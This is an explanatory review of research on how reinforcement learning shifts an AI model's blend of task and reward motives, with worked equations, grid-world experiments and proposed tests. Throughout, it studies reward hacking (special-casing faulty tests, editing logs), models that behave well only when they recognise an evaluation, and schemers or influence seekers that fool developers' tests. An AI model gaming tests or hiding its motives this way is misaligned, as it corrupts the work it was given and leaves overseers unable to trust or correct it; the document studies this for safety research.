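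A motive's fitness is often easy to work out from its position in the graph. A competent agent that wants high reward is maximally fit, because only reward determines which patterns gain influence in this simple graph. The fitness of wanting a high number in the log files can depend on the model's capability. If a weaker model's best method is to pass the tests, its reward also rises and training strengthens the motive. If a more capable model learns to edit the log without changing the reward that training uses, the motive gains no influence.

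When the grader is flawed, an agent with the motives developers intend does not earn the most reward. An agent that wants only correct code passes nineteen of the twenty tests, and it may lose points with the reward model for writing short comments. Mallen and Shlegeris expect such mismatches to become harder to avoid as companies train on more difficult tasks. Developers can correct the grader or change the instructions so that they ask for the behaviour that is rewarded. Inoculation prompting takes the second approach by telling the model during training that the unwanted behaviour is allowed.

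A kludge can also be maximally fit if it contains the right motives in the right proportions, so a model with blended motives can earn full reward without becoming a pure reward seeker. Suppose the agent keeps its strong interest in correct code and adds one narrow motive, to satisfy date tests that ignore leap years. It now passes all twenty tests, just as a pure reward seeker does. The twentieth of the reward it had been missing was the only thing pushing weight from the task to reward, and the narrow motive has supplied it. An intended motive could survive in this way, with a weaker kludge making up the reward it would otherwise lose.

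The arrangement lasts only while the gaps stay the same. If the next batch of tasks contains tests that round prices wrongly, the agent loses reward again until it acquires another narrow motive. Meanwhile, a general wish to score well would have the advantage. But the batches may not vary that much. Mallen and Shlegeris think it highly plausible that developers use only a few kinds of reward function, such as one fixed reward model and sets of test cases. An agent could then get maximum reward with one motive for each, such as a wish to get high scores from that reward model and a wish to make tests pass.

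A motive that is not maximally fit can still keep a large share of the influence. Mallen and Shlegeris treat fitness as evidence to combine with other considerations, such as how strongly pretraining favours a motive. They compare this to Bayesian inference, in which a hypothesis that starts out likely can remain likely after somewhat unfavourable evidence. Developers can raise the starting likelihood of the intended motives by making them very salient to the model, for example through a written specification of how it should behave.

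### Turner's case against reward as the goal

Turner's 2022 argument gives another reason to think that a task motive persists. When someone eats pizza with friends, the taste releases reward in the brain, which then strengthens the thoughts that led to the meal, such as "the pizza shop is nearby" and "it'll be fun to see my friends". It strengthens a wish for reward only if the person was already thinking about how rewarding the pizza would be. Turner argues that the most direct way for an agent to become more of a reward seeker is to already make some decisions for the sake of reward.

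A blend meets this condition by definition. Turner's mechanism therefore gives a reason to doubt that a pure task motive would turn into reward seeking, but it is much less reassuring about a model that already has both motives. A (3, 1) agent adds the special-case line in 12% of the episodes with the faulty test. Whenever it does so because of the reward, training can strengthen that reasoning.

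Theorems guarantee that some learning algorithms end up with the behaviour that earns the most reward. Turner replies that real training doesn't meet the theorems' conditions, because they require the agent to explore far more widely than it ever will. If the guarantees applied to people, anyone who would find a drug extremely rewarding would eventually travel across the world to take it. But most people never try the drug, so their brains never reinforce taking it.

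Turner also argues that capable agents will protect the values they already have. An agent that cares about putting trash in the bin can foresee that if it keeps pressing its own reward button, it will come to care about the button and stop collecting trash, so it leaves the button alone. The same foresight might lead a model that cares about correct code to avoid trying hacks at all, as a reader of the behavioural selection essay proposed for an aligned model. The reply was that this works only if the aligned values already control everything the model does, and that they probably couldn't have gained that much control unless the model had hacked. In a blend they lack that control, so the reward motive can still lead the model to try a hack now and then.

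Turner doesn't think the outcome must be pure in either direction. Turner expects that most people, if offered either pizza without the pleasure or the pleasure without the pizza, would choose the pleasure unless they were very hungry. This suggests to Turner that people are weakly motivated by experience as well as by things in the world. If people are a fair model of reinforcement learning, a long history of reward has left them with a blend of motivations. The comparison is loose, since human brains and language models learn in very different ways, and people haven't been selected for their performance on thousands of tasks scored by a faulty grader.

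### Slack and hacks that the model never tries

Training can purify a blend only to the extent that it selects against behaviour that earns less than the maximum reward. Carlsmith (2023), in *On "slack" in training*, uses *slack* for the room training leaves for such behaviour. With little slack, training resembles an intense financial firm that immediately fires anyone who falls behind in making profits. With a lot of slack, it resembles a firm where employees drink martinis at lunch and only occasionally need to make some profit. An agent that passes nineteen tests out of twenty would not last in the first firm but would do very well in the second.

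Slack is different from variety in the training episodes. Even intense pressure can't weaken the wish for gold if training never includes a cupcake. The remedy is to include such situations deliberately, which Carlsmith calls "mundane adversarial training". A blend can therefore last because training never includes the conflict, or because it does but penalises the loss too weakly. More intense training on the same episodes would remove only the second kind of blend.

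Carlsmith's impression in 2023 was that reinforcement learning left more slack than pretraining, but he thought developers could probably reduce slack by training longer and on more data. Mallen and Shlegeris likewise expect pretraining to influence behaviour less as companies optimise behaviour harder, for example with more reinforcement learning. If they are right, the case for lasting blends is weaker for newer models than for those Carlsmith had in mind.

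Reinforcement learning also can reinforce only what a model does. Mallen and Shlegeris think that many current models probably finish training without trying certain hacks that would have earned more reward. An agent that never writes a line to special-case the faulty test passes nineteen tests every time, so training has no higher-scoring attempt to reinforce. An agent might also try a crude version of a hack early in training, such as deleting the faulty test, and give up on the idea after a few penalties, even though a subtler version would have succeeded.

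How much protection this gives depends on the blend. An agent with almost no interest in reward may never find the hack, while one that often reasons about graders will search for it. Unexplored hacks are therefore a better reason to expect a small reward weight to stay small than to expect a (2, 2) blend to stay unchanged.

None of this shows that the motives that survive training will be good. Carlsmith thinks it is wishful to count on slack for alignment, because slack makes a model's goals more uncertain without favouring the goals developers want. One possible reply is that a policy such as "just be honest" is simpler or more natural than the alternatives, and some people do stay honest when they aren't rewarded for it. Carlsmith is wary of this reply too, and would prefer less slack so that developers could be more confident about what kind of model they have.

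### Motives that are tangled up with skills

Describing training as shifting weight from one motive to another suggests that a network stores its motives separately from its abilities. Carlsmith, in *"Clean" vs. "messy" goal-directedness*, describes this as a goal slot attached to a goal-pursuing engine. If a model is clean in this sense, SGD can replace "write correct code" with "get a high score" in the slot, and all the model's knowledge and planning ability immediately serve the new goal. A messy model has no such slot because its goals and skills are tangled together.

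Carlsmith suspects that people act partly from planning and partly from habit. They can plan for unfamiliar goals, but they also reach for a cookie when they pass the jar, without having decided to. Such habits are often useful. A bond trader with the right rules of thumb will often do better than one who reasons explicitly about every trade, even though the same rules would fail for cryptocurrency.

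To show how values and abilities mix, Carlsmith imagines two equally able applicants for a job on a factory farm. Bob loves animals and wants the job so he can donate his wages to animal-welfare causes. Fred doesn't care about animals or the money, but enjoys doing the farm's tasks as efficiently as possible. Fred will probably do the job better, because however hard Bob tries, his compassion distracts him and makes him handle the animals more gently.

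The example is about schemers, but it also applies to blends. A coding model's concern for correct code may include noticing edge cases and working towards clean designs. If SGD weakened the concern, it might damage these skills too, and the model would lose reward in the many episodes where the tests are right. This would help keep the task motive in place. But a model whose motives interfere with each other, as Bob's do, performs worse than one with a single motive, so training would favour reducing the interference. Messiness therefore makes a motive harder to remove only if the motive contributes to skill. A reward motive could be just as hard to remove as a task motive if the model learned many of its skills while thinking about graders.

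### Whether the order of learning lasts

If training strongly favours one kind of model and can always find a way to it, the order in which a model learns its motives doesn't affect the final result. Carlsmith takes this possibility seriously but assumes for most of the argument that order can have a lasting influence. SGD moves in small steps, each of which has to improve the score, and this makes some distant sets of motives hard to reach. For example, turning a wish for coins on this episode into a wish for coins over all time may bring no benefit until the change is complete.

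A blend faces less of an obstacle, because even a slight increase in the weight on reward makes the model pass slightly more tests. But adding a narrow motive to pass a faulty test is also a small change, and which change SGD makes may depend on what the model already wants and thinks about. Carlsmith argues that, other things being equal, early training leaves a model near the specified goal, since that is what the grader rewards. For instance, a model that wants round gold things needs only a small adjustment to want gold coins. By the same reasoning, an agent that already wants correct code may need only a small exception for faulty tests, while one that already thinks a lot about graders may be closer to wanting reward in every context.

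Mallen and Shlegeris accept that strong dependence on training order is plausible, and say their model would then be of little use for predicting motives. Their causal graph describes a single typical episode and can't represent a long history in which each update depends on earlier ones.

Later training could also purify a blend in favour of the intended task. *Optimisation over non-stationary distributions creates weirder minds*, a 2026 proposal, suggests that developers could mix training objectives so that a model with a conditional tendency to hack becomes a more coherent generalist and, hopefully, keeps the traits they want. This depends on skilful mixing, and it would be hard for developers to know whether they had strengthened the right motive.

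Finally, Carlsmith thinks a model might reflect on what it really wants and resolve the inconsistencies in its motives, especially if training leaves significant slack. The behavioural selection model does not include reflection. A model with blended motives could conclude that it cares about the work and that its interest in scores is a bad habit, or the reverse, and the argument about gold cupcakes gives no basis for predicting which.

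### When developers select against visible reward seeking

Companies test a model after training it, and if they dislike the results, they change the training. Mallen and Shlegeris point out that this puts a reward seeker in a double bind, because behaviour that earns reward in training can fail the tests that decide whether the company releases the model. In principle, testing could therefore push a model with blended motives back towards the intended task.

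How far training reduces the reward motive depends on the tests developers use. Suppose they offer a model rewards for worse work and keep adjusting its training until it declines every offer. If accepting the most tempting offer means losing half as much task value as the model gains in reward, a model whose reward weight is 0.4 times its task weight will decline them all. The developers have made the reward motive smaller, but they have no reason to continue, so the model is still motivated by both reward and the task.

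Worse, developers who repeatedly train against close substitutes for their evaluations may teach the model to recognise evaluations and behave well when it notices one. Mallen and Shlegeris think this happened to some extent with Anthropic's Claude 4.5 Sonnet. Redwood Research warns that selecting against visible reward seeking could also produce an *influence seeker*, a model that gives up reward when necessary to keep shaping what the AI does. Such a model would turn down the offers, and developers would wrongly conclude from its answers that the task motive had replaced the reward motive.

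The usual reply is that developers can keep some of their best tests out of training. Redwood Research thinks this wouldn't be exceptionally difficult for a company that was not in a race. But if training keeps producing misaligned models, good tests will keep detecting them, and the company must then choose between releasing a visibly misaligned model, training against the warning signs and falling behind its competitors.

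### When training changes beliefs and leaves motives alone

All of these arguments assume that a model's motives have changed when it starts hacking more. But in Mallen and Shlegeris's example of an aligned model that refuses to hardcode an answer, training may change only what the model believes the developers want.

The same can happen to a blend. Suppose a (3, 1) agent writes correct code in 88% of episodes with the faulty date test, but only 12% after further training. Its weights may have changed to (1, 3), or they may still be (3, 1) and the agent may now think there is a two-thirds chance that the developers want 365 days. In the second case, the expected task value of correct code is 1/3 − 2/3 = −1/3, so the log-odds of writing it are 3 × (−1/3) − 1 = −2, which also gives 12%. If the developers explain that they want the real calendar and that the faulty test still counts, the agent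 with the changed belief returns to 88%, while the one with changed weights stays at 12%.

Whether training changes the model's motives or its beliefs about what the developers want should depend partly on what else the model knows. If the instructions clearly forbid special-case lines, the model can't easily keep believing that the developers want them, so training is more likely to change its motives. If the instructions don't mention them, the belief is quite reasonable, since developers usually do write tests that reflect what they want. Vague instructions could therefore preserve a task motive during training, but leave the model misunderstanding the task.

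A change in belief can cause harm because the model may apply the new belief to users who never explain what they want. A false belief that survives correction is also hard to distinguish from a motive. Mallen and Shlegeris acknowledge that the line between the two can be ambiguous. In a messy model, there may be no fact about the network that determines which one it has.

### Where the two cases part

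The two sides mostly agree that a model will hack more if it repeatedly meets the same conflict, tries both actions and earns more from the hack. They disagree about what has to change inside the model and how often such episodes occur in training.

If graders make many different mistakes, narrow exceptions to the task motive keep failing, which gives a general wish for reward a lasting advantage. A few exceptions are enough if graders make the same few mistakes throughout training, and the task motive can then keep most of its influence. Developers could partly check which is the case by auditing a sample of their training tasks and counting the kinds of grading error, but they would miss errors that only a model looking for reward would discover.

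The argument that training purifies a blend also assumes that small differences have time to accumulate. Mallen and Shlegeris note that strong enough selection eventually outweighs some starting tendencies, including those from pretraining, but not others. If a slight preference for simplicity takes ten times as long as the training run to have an effect, the company will release a blend whether or not the blend is stable in the long run. Carlsmith uses the cupcakes to argue for the direction in which the weights move, but not for how fast they move.

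## Mathematical models of how a blend changes during training

Carlsmith's gold cupcakes example shows which way training pushes a blend, and a mathematical model can estimate how fast. The model's predictions depend on how it represents the blend. An agent might reason about either the task or reward on each attempt, with training changing how often it does each, or both motives might influence every decision. These two assumptions lead to different equations and sometimes to opposite predictions. The worked examples below use invented numbers, except where they come from a named source.

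### Two ways of reasoning that compete

Suppose a coding agent starts each attempt by thinking either about what the user needs or about what the grader rewards. Let p be the share of attempts on which it thinks about reward. The replicator equation, from evolutionary game theory, describes how the share of a variant in a population grows when its fitness is above average. With reward in place of fitness and only two variants, it becomes

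change in the log-odds of reward reasoning per step = average reward with reward reasoning − average reward with task reasoning

Now suppose that 1% of episodes are conflict episodes, that hacking earns 0.5 more reward in each, and that the agent hacks only when it reasons about reward. If the two ways of reasoning earn the same in all other episodes, reasoning about reward earns 0.01 × 0.5 = 0.005 more on average, so its log-odds rise by 0.005 a step. Starting from a 10% share (log-odds of −2.2), it reaches 50% in about 440 steps and 90% in another 440. A different learning rate would scale all these times by the same factor, so they are useful mainly for comparison.

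Real training algorithms don't follow the replicator equation exactly. *Demonstrating Generalization Failures via Mixtures of Conditional Policies* (Barzdukas, Peck and colleagues, 2026) shows that the equation describes the natural gradient, a method that corrects for how strongly each parameter affects the model's choices. A plain policy gradient lacks this correction. If a single parameter sets the log-odds, the plain gradient multiplies each change in them by p(1 − p), which is 0.09 at a share of 10% and 0.25 at 50%. The agent then takes about 2,660 steps to get from 10% to 50%. If each way of reasoning has its own parameter, as in the paper's equations, the log-odds move twice as fast and the same shift takes about 1,330 steps.

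The difference is much larger when reward reasoning starts out rare. From a share of 1%, the replicator equation needs about 920 steps to reach 50%, while the plain gradient with one parameter needs about 21,600. A wish for reward could therefore stay rare for a whole training run even though every step pushes it up.

Without conflict episodes, and with equal skill, the two ways of reasoning earn the same reward and p doesn't change. But a small difference in skill can outweigh the conflicts, because agreement episodes are much more common. If task reasoning earns just over 0.005 more reward in the other 99% of episodes, the difference cancels the whole advantage of hacking. Thinking about the grader might distract the agent enough to lose that much reward, or it might help the agent work out vague requirements, which would give reward reasoning a further advantage.

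Penalties can also reverse the trend. Suppose an undetected hack earns 0.5 more than honest work and a detected one earns 1 less. Hacking breaks even when the grader catches one hack in three. If the grader catches half, hacking loses 0.25 on average, the log-odds of reward reasoning fall by 0.0025 a step, and its share drops from 50% to 10% in about 880 steps. However, a capable agent that reasons about reward would learn to stop trying hacks that usually fail. Both ways of reasoning would then earn the same, and the share of reward reasoning would stop falling well before zero.

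### Two motives in the same decision

In the two-weight choice model, the task weight w_T and the reward weight w_R both contribute to the log-odds of each action. Let P be the probability that the agent takes the better-rewarded action. In an agreement episode, the log-odds of that action are w_T + w_R, so a small increase in either weight has the same effect on P. If the better action earns 1 more reward than the other, the policy gradient gives

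agreement episode: change in w_T = change in w_R = P(1 − P)

Both weights rise by the same amount, and the difference between them stays the same. In a conflict episode, the log-odds of the better-rewarded action are w_R − w_T. If hacking gains g more reward, the gradient gives

conflict episode: change in w_R = g·P(1 − P), change in w_T = −g·P(1 − P)

The reward weight rises and the task weight falls by the same amount, so their sum stays constant. Episodes in which both actions earn the same reward don't change either weight.

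Take the (3, 1) agent, and let 1% of its training episodes be conflicts in which hacking gains 0.5. The equations then give these results:

| Steps | Task weight | Reward weight | Hacks in conflict episodes | Does better work when reward is equal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.0 | 1.0 | 12% | 95% |
| 1,125 | 3.9 | 3.9 | 50% | 98% |
| 2,250 | 3.2 | 5.2 | 88% | 96% |
| 10,000 | 2.8 | 7.1 | 99% | 94% |

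After 10,000 steps, the agent hacks at almost every opportunity, yet its task weight is nearly as large as at the start. With more training, the task weight settles at about 2.6 while the reward weight keeps growing. The agent looks like a pure reward seeker in conflict episodes, but it would still do good work if it were sure that nobody was scoring it. By contrast, when two ways of reasoning compete, an increase in one reduces the other, and an agent that reasons about reward 99% of the time has hardly any concern left for the task. A rising rate of hacking is therefore weak evidence that the task motive has disappeared, and equal-reward episodes would be a better test.

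Apollo Research's *11 open empirical problems in reward seeking* (July 2026) limits this effect to cases where the AI notices the conflict and is right about what the grader rewards. In the two-weight model, an agent that doesn't see that the hack is bad for the task doesn't have to override its task motivation to choose the hack, so its task weight doesn't fall.

### Why weight decay can favour an even blend

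Developers often train networks with weight decay, which shrinks each parameter slightly at every step in proportion to its size. This amounts to a penalty on the sum of the squared weights. Agents with weights (4, 0), (3, 1) and (2, 2) do equally well in agreement episodes, but their penalties are 16, 10 and 8, so weight decay favours the even blend.

For example, suppose an agent starts at (4, 0), trains only on agreement episodes, and loses a thousandth of each weight at every step. The difference between its weights halves about every 690 steps, and the weights settle near (2.9, 2.9), where the updates from agreement episodes balance the decay. The agent started out motivated only by the task and ends up motivated equally by task and reward, even though the two never conflicted during training.

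This result depends heavily on treating the two motives as equally easy to learn. If a given change to the network's parameters moves the task weight twice as far as the reward weight, squared decay favours a task weight four times the reward weight, such as (3.2, 0.8). A penalty on the absolute size of the weights would be the same for (4, 0) and (2, 2). Real networks spread each motive over many parameters, so weight decay may not act on the motives in this simple way.

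A model similar to the two-weight model has had some success with real agents. *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning* (Brown and Young, 2026) describes an agent's goals with ten hidden values, one for each colour or shape that an object can have. An object's features together determine how much the agent values it, and the probability that the agent pursues the object depends on that value through the same S-shaped curve as in the two-weight model. Brown and Young then simulate how training would change the hidden values, using a matrix of "saliency" settings that allows the agent to learn some features faster than others.

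In these equations, each stage of training moves the values in a single direction, set by the features of the rewarded object, until the total value of that object reaches a fixed level. For a blend with equally salient motives and a level of 4, agreement training would move an agent from (2, 0) to (3, 1) and stop there. An agent that started at (4, 0) wouldn't change, because its task motive alone already reached that level. A strong task motive could thus prevent a reward motive from forming in agreement episodes, unless weight decay slowly brought the total back below the fixed level.

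Brown and Young fitted 57 parameters to 298 agents trained in mazes. When they fitted the parameters only to agents trained in one stage, the method still predicted the preferences of agents trained in two. The agents chose between visible objects and had no concept of a grader, so the result supports the form of the equations more than their application to reward seeking.

### Skill, learnability and transfer

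The calculations so far assume that the agent's skill never changes. *Physics of RL*, a post from March 2026, drops this assumption to study when training produces a model that habitually thinks about reward. It classifies each attempt as either reward-seeking or not. In any one environment, meaning one kind of training task with its grader,

average reward = p × reward-seeking skill + (1 − p) × local skill

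Here p is the model's *propensity* for reward-seeking reasoning. The reward-seeking *skill* is the average reward it earns when it reasons this way, and the local skill is the average reward it earns when it instead uses habits suited to the environment. *Learnability* is how quickly each skill improves. A skill also improves faster the more often the model uses it, and both skills can eventually reach the same maximum. *Transfer* is how much a change in one environment carries over to others, and it can differ between the propensity and the two skills.

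With one environment and a low initial propensity, reward seeking can win in two ways. Its skill may start higher than the local skill, which then doesn't catch up too quickly. Or its skill may start with no advantage but improve so fast that it soon overtakes the local skill.

The replicator equation illustrates this race. Suppose reward reasoning starts with a share of 1% and earns 0.4 more reward, but the gap shrinks by 5% at every step as the local skill improves. The gaps add up to 0.4 ÷ 0.05 = 8, which raises the log-odds from −4.6 to 3.4 and the share to 97%. If the gap shrinks by 20% at every step, the gaps add up to only 2 and the share ends at 7%. Both agents finish with the same skill and the same score, so developers could not tell from the reward that the first had become a reward seeker.

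*Physics of RL* then adds more environments. If the environments are alike and equally connected, the equations are the same as for a single environment, except that each learnability grows with the number of environments. When reward-seeking skill transfers much better than local skill, adding environments always favours reward seeking, and in most cases reward seeking wins if there are enough of them. When reward-seeking skill transfers only about as well as the habit of thinking about reward, more environments help reward seeking only if it already has a skill gap in its favour or is very quick to learn.

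"Critical diversity" is the post's term for the number of environments at which reward seeking takes over. This number is higher when reward-seeking reasoning is rarer before training. Plotting critical diversity against this starting propensity on logarithmic axes gives a roughly straight line. The line stays roughly straight in simulations with up to 10,000 environments, in which initial skills and learnabilities vary at random and transfer weakens as environments become less similar. Its slope was similar for three ways of arranging the environments. The absolute numbers mean little, because the simulations rescale each arrangement so that the critical diversities match at one starting propensity.

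The steepness of the boundary probably depends on the training algorithm. If the initial share of reward reasoning falls from 1% to 0.01%, the total push needed to reach 50% doubles under the replicator equation but grows about ninetyfold under the plain gradient. Forecasting how much diversity produces a reward seeker would therefore require modeling the training algorithm correctly.

Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, derive an exact rule for transfer in a simplified language model that chooses a strategy before it answers. When training changes the log-odds between two strategies on one kind of prompt, the log-odds on another kind change by that amount multiplied by the overlap between the two prompts' features. For example, if reward reasoning rises from 10% to 90% on a coding task that has an overlap of 0.1 with ordinary chat, its share in chat rises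 only from 10% to 15%. But if the same rise occurs on ten unrelated training tasks that each have an overlap of 0.1 with chat, the share in chat reaches 90%. On this account, a motive can stay mostly confined to coding while training is narrow, then spread to chat as training becomes more varied.

Real models seem to differ in how well such tendencies transfer. EleutherAI's *Investigating reward hacking* describes a set of about 750 coding problems with 26 types of exploit. In supervised fine-tuning experiments, the tendency to hack transferred to other problems much more readily in GPT-OSS models than in Qwen 3 models. The experiments measured hacking, which could be a habit rather than a pursuit of reward, but they suggest that the same varied training could affect two models quite differently.

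### Objections to sorting attempts into two kinds

One reader of *Physics of RL* objected that its mathematical model ignores the resources each skill takes up. If one general reward-seeking skill can replace hundreds of local ones, it should win however rare it is at first, because it gives the same performance with far fewer resources. But if reward seeking works only by relying on local skills, the AI has to learn those anyway, and the benefit of reward seeking may not justify the additional resources. Accounting for resources could therefore favor reward seeking or count against it, depending on how much the two kinds of skill overlap. *Physics of RL* assumes that they don't overlap at all, which it acknowledges is probably unrealistic, and says that reward seeking would win more easily if it could use local skills.

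The same reader pointed out that arithmetic probably transfers very well between environments and isn't reward seeking. This is a serious problem for applying the result to blends. The post treats everything other than reward seeking as a local skill, but an intention to do what the user wants can be as general as a wish for reward. Another reader suggested that drives specific to one context might make the best strategies there easier to notice and learn, which would also reduce the advantage of thinking about reward.

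One reader also objected that the two categories combine separate questions, whether the agent plans ahead and whether it treats the grading process as something it can influence. An agent could learn to tamper with its own score in small steps, each reinforced by training, without planning to. *Physics of RL* lists the two-way classification among its unrealistic assumptions. The classification fails for a blend in which both motives bear on one decision. An agent that writes careful code partly for the user and partly for the score is not doing either kind of reasoning exclusively, and classifying each attempt as reward-seeking or not would miss how its weights change.

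### What the model starts with

When two motives earn the same reward, their balance before reinforcement learning can still affect the outcome. Geodesic, an AI safety research group, illustrated this in July 2026 with a model that chooses among three actions, two of which earn the same high reward while the third earns less. Under a plain policy gradient, whichever high-reward action starts out more likely eventually dominates. Each action's parameter changes in proportion to its reward minus the average reward, multiplied by how often the model takes it, so the more common of the two high-reward actions gets the larger increase and its lead grows.

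Barzdukas and colleagues prove that this lead keeps growing as long as some worse option exists. Suppose an agent reasons well about the task on 30% of attempts and about reward on 10%, and fails on the other 60%. There are no conflict episodes, so both kinds of successful reasoning earn the same reward. By the time failures have fallen to 1%, the plain gradient has raised task reasoning to 95% and cut reward reasoning to 4%. If the two starting rates had been swapped, the agent would have become an almost pure reward seeker.

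The natural gradient would keep the original ratio of three to one, giving 74% and 25%. Cheng and colleagues get a similar result with a very small penalty for moving away from the starting model. The strategies that survive training keep their original proportions, whereas without the penalty the model collapses onto the most likely ones. Whether agreement training preserves or purifies a blend could therefore depend on a technical setting that developers chose for other reasons.

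Geodesic also shows that chance affects the outcome. Training estimates the gradient from a limited number of attempts, so an agent that starts evenly balanced can shift toward either motive if it happens to try one action more often in the first few steps. Two training runs from the same checkpoint could therefore end with different motives. Small batches and large updates increase this effect.

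Starting with mostly honest behaviour protects a model less when hacking earns more reward. In another of Geodesic's examples, honest attempts succeed 80% of the time and hacks always succeed. When the two start out equally likely, the model learns to hack. When hacking starts out rare, the model learns the honest solution first but switches to hacking if training continues long enough, so a strong task motive only delays hacking. Random sampling makes some runs switch early even from starting points that look safe. The wrong behaviour can also gain the early lead. *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents* (2026) found that capable agents settled on strategies that earned reward locally before they had discovered the safe ones.

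Geodesic's last example replaces actions with motives. An aligned and a misaligned motive produce identical behaviour in training but different behaviour elsewhere. Whichever motive is more common at the start comes to dominate, but the success rate during training looks the same in every run. Geodesic calls a model with several such motives behind one action a "motivational superposition". It also suggests that training may gradually shift weight to the honest motive, because a scheming motive sometimes leads to defection and so accounts slightly less well for the good behaviour that training rewards.

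Barzdukas and colleagues tested a version of this idea on small language models. They fine-tuned a Gemma model to reason in either English or Chinese. When it reasoned in English, it answered questions labelled A and refused those labelled B, and when it reasoned in Chinese it did the reverse. They then rewarded only correct answers to B questions. Chinese reasoning rose from 42% to 97% on B questions and from 40% to 95% on A questions, where the share of correct answers fell from 55% to 11%. Training had selected a way of reasoning that was never directly rewarded, and the change spread to questions outside the training. Motives that arise naturally may not behave so neatly, because the researchers built both ways of reasoning into the model and tied each to its own pattern of refusals.

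### Predictions to test on language models

Training only on episodes where task and reward agree would distinguish several of these models. Researchers could create a blend in which the task motive is stronger, train it on these episodes, and measure how often it hacks in tests that don't affect training. If two ways of reasoning compete under a plain gradient, hacking should become rarer. If both motives influence each decision, the rate should stay about the same, or rise towards 50% if weight decay acts directly on the motives. Researchers would have to correct for any increase in skill, since a more capable model may hack more with the same motives.

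Adding conflict episodes would test the predicted speed of the change. Under the replicator equation, doubling either the frequency of conflicts or the reward for hacking doubles the rate at which the log-odds of reward reasoning rise. Under a plain gradient, that rate also depends on the share of reward reasoning. It is low at first, highest at a share of 50% and low again near 100%.

*Physics of RL* proposes to measure skill gaps, learnability and transfer in model organisms, because existing training runs are too complicated to check one assumption at a time. Researchers would fine-tune a model to reason about reward fairly often, then train it in single environments to see whether larger skill gaps lead to faster change. They would next train it on groups of environments, where, if the theory is right, reward reasoning should be able to take over from a lower starting share when the group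 is larger. Geodesic suggests a simpler experiment on a harmless trait, such as a tendency to call software bugs goblins. Researchers could vary how often the model does this before training to see how far the starting share determines the final one, and repeat the runs to see how much is due to luck.

Inoculation prompting, which tells the model that the rewarded behaviour is intended, offers another test. In the two-weight model, a believable instruction turns a conflict episode into an agreement episode, so the task weight stops falling but the reward weight still rises. Apollo Research similarly expects the technique to slow the growth of reward seeking without stopping it. The technique could even speed up that growth by drawing attention to conflicts the model hadn't noticed. Telling the model that the rewarded behaviour is *not* intended should make reward seeking grow much faster.

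Højmark and colleagues found that reward seeking rose along a training run of OpenAI's o3, but most of these equations are consistent with a rise. To choose between them, researchers would also need to know how often that run's graders rewarded the wrong behaviour, how much reward was at stake, and whether o3 detected these cases.

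## Experiments on small agents that learned two goals at once

In a simple video game, researchers can control how often two goals conflict and which one earns the reward. Since 2021, they have run such experiments on small neural networks that learn only from the game. Some of the trained agents pursued two goals, and the experiments give a rough idea of how many conflicts must occur in training to remove one of them.

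### The coin at the end of the level

The earliest of these experiments used CoinRun, a game in which an agent starts at the left of a level and dodges enemies and obstacles. It earns points only for touching the coin, which gives 10 points and ends the episode. Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained agents on 100,000 randomly generated levels, always with the coin against the wall at the right-hand end. When they moved the coin, the agents still dodged enemies competently but generally ran past it.

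The agent may have kept a weak tendency to seek the coin. Langosco and colleagues estimated how often an agent that couldn't see the coin would miss it, and their agent missed it somewhat less often than that. But a follow-up study, *CoinRun* (2023), suggests that a small difference like this may instead arise because the agent had learned to avoid monsters, lava and getting stuck.

When Langosco and colleagues placed the coin at random in just 2% of the training levels, the agent ignored the coin much less often, and larger shares reduced this further. In a replication, *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022), the agent learned to find coins anywhere even though the coin's position varied only within the last fifth of each training level.

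The two parts of the CoinRun agent learned different things. The "actor" chose the moves, and the "critic" predicted how much reward would follow. The critic's predictions were highest beside the end wall, and the presence of a coin made no clear difference to them. When the researchers made the wall permeable, the actor ran straight through it all 114 times it got there, leaving the place where the critic predicted the most reward. So a network can predict reward without choosing its actions to match the prediction.

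In another of the team's games, Keys and Chests, an agent earned reward only for opening chests, and each chest used up a key. The training levels had twice as many chests as keys, so another key was almost always useful. In test levels with twice as many keys as chests, the agent went out of its way to collect every key before it opened the last chest, even though half of the keys were useless. It had come to pursue keys as well as chests, though keys were only a means to reward.

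### A maze network drawn to cheese and to a corner

The clearest example of mixed goals in this early work is a network that Langosco and colleagues trained to find cheese in mazes. During training, the cheese was somewhere in the 5×5 block of squares at the top right. The network could earn full reward by heading for the top right and then turning towards the cheese when it got close, so training did not select against either tendency.

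In *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network*, Mini, Grietzer and colleagues (2023) tested this network on 5,239 mazes in which the cheese lay outside the block and the routes to the cheese and the corner diverged. The agent reached the cheese in 71.4% of them. In the others it often headed for the corner, but in some it went to neither.

The agent was less likely to get the cheese when the cheese was far from the corner, many steps from the fork, or far from the fork in a straight line. Mini and colleagues combined these three distances in a log-odds formula, much like the two-weight model of choice. The formula predicted the outcome correctly in 82.4% of mazes, compared with 71.4% for always guessing "cheese". The distance between the cheese and the corner mattered most, since accuracy fell to 75.9% without it.

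The straight-line distance is the most revealing of the three. Because of the walls, it doesn't determine how soon the agent can collect its reward, so an agent that planned only for reward would ignore it and count steps. This agent seems more likely to go to the cheese when it is close in a straight line. Mini and colleagues are less sure of this effect than of the effect of steps, but they found it even after controlling for the number of steps. They conclude that the network's goals depend on context, which means that the 71.4% figure reflects the mix of mazes in the test as much as the agent.

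They then looked for these goals inside the network. A layer about halfway through has 128 grids of numbers, called channels, and 11 of these tracked the location of the cheese. When the researchers replaced the numbers in those 11 channels with numbers from a maze where the cheese was somewhere else, the agent's preferred move at the fork changed in 40% of cases, compared with 11% when the cheese was in the same place. Raising one of the layer's 32,768 numbers often sent the agent to the corresponding part of the maze, though this worked less well for places far from its usual route to the corner. Moving the cheese itself steered the agent better than any of these edits, so the 11 channels can't be the whole mechanism.

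Mini and colleagues could also alter the agent's attraction to the cheese and to the corner separately. They recorded the network's activity in a maze with cheese and in the same maze without it. Subtracting the difference from the network's activity as the agent moved made it much less likely to choose the cheese. They made a similar comparison for the corner, and adding that difference made the agent more likely to go there. The two edits also worked together. However, adding the cheese difference didn't make the agent seek cheese more, and subtracting the corner difference didn't weaken its attraction to the corner, so the network evidently doesn't store two weights that researchers can raise and lower at will.

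The first edit also may not have changed a goal at all. Subtracting the cheese recording often had the same effect as hiding the cheese, so the agent may still have had the goal of reaching cheese but failed to detect any. The same problem arises in language models, where a changed motive is hard to tell from a changed belief.

A later analysis of this network, *Localizing goal misgeneralization in a maze solving policy*, found that many channels in its last convolutional layer encode a move up, down, left or right. These channels pointed toward the cheese when it was in the 5×5 block, but often toward the top right when it was elsewhere. The network therefore seems to resolve much of the conflict between the two goals before that layer.

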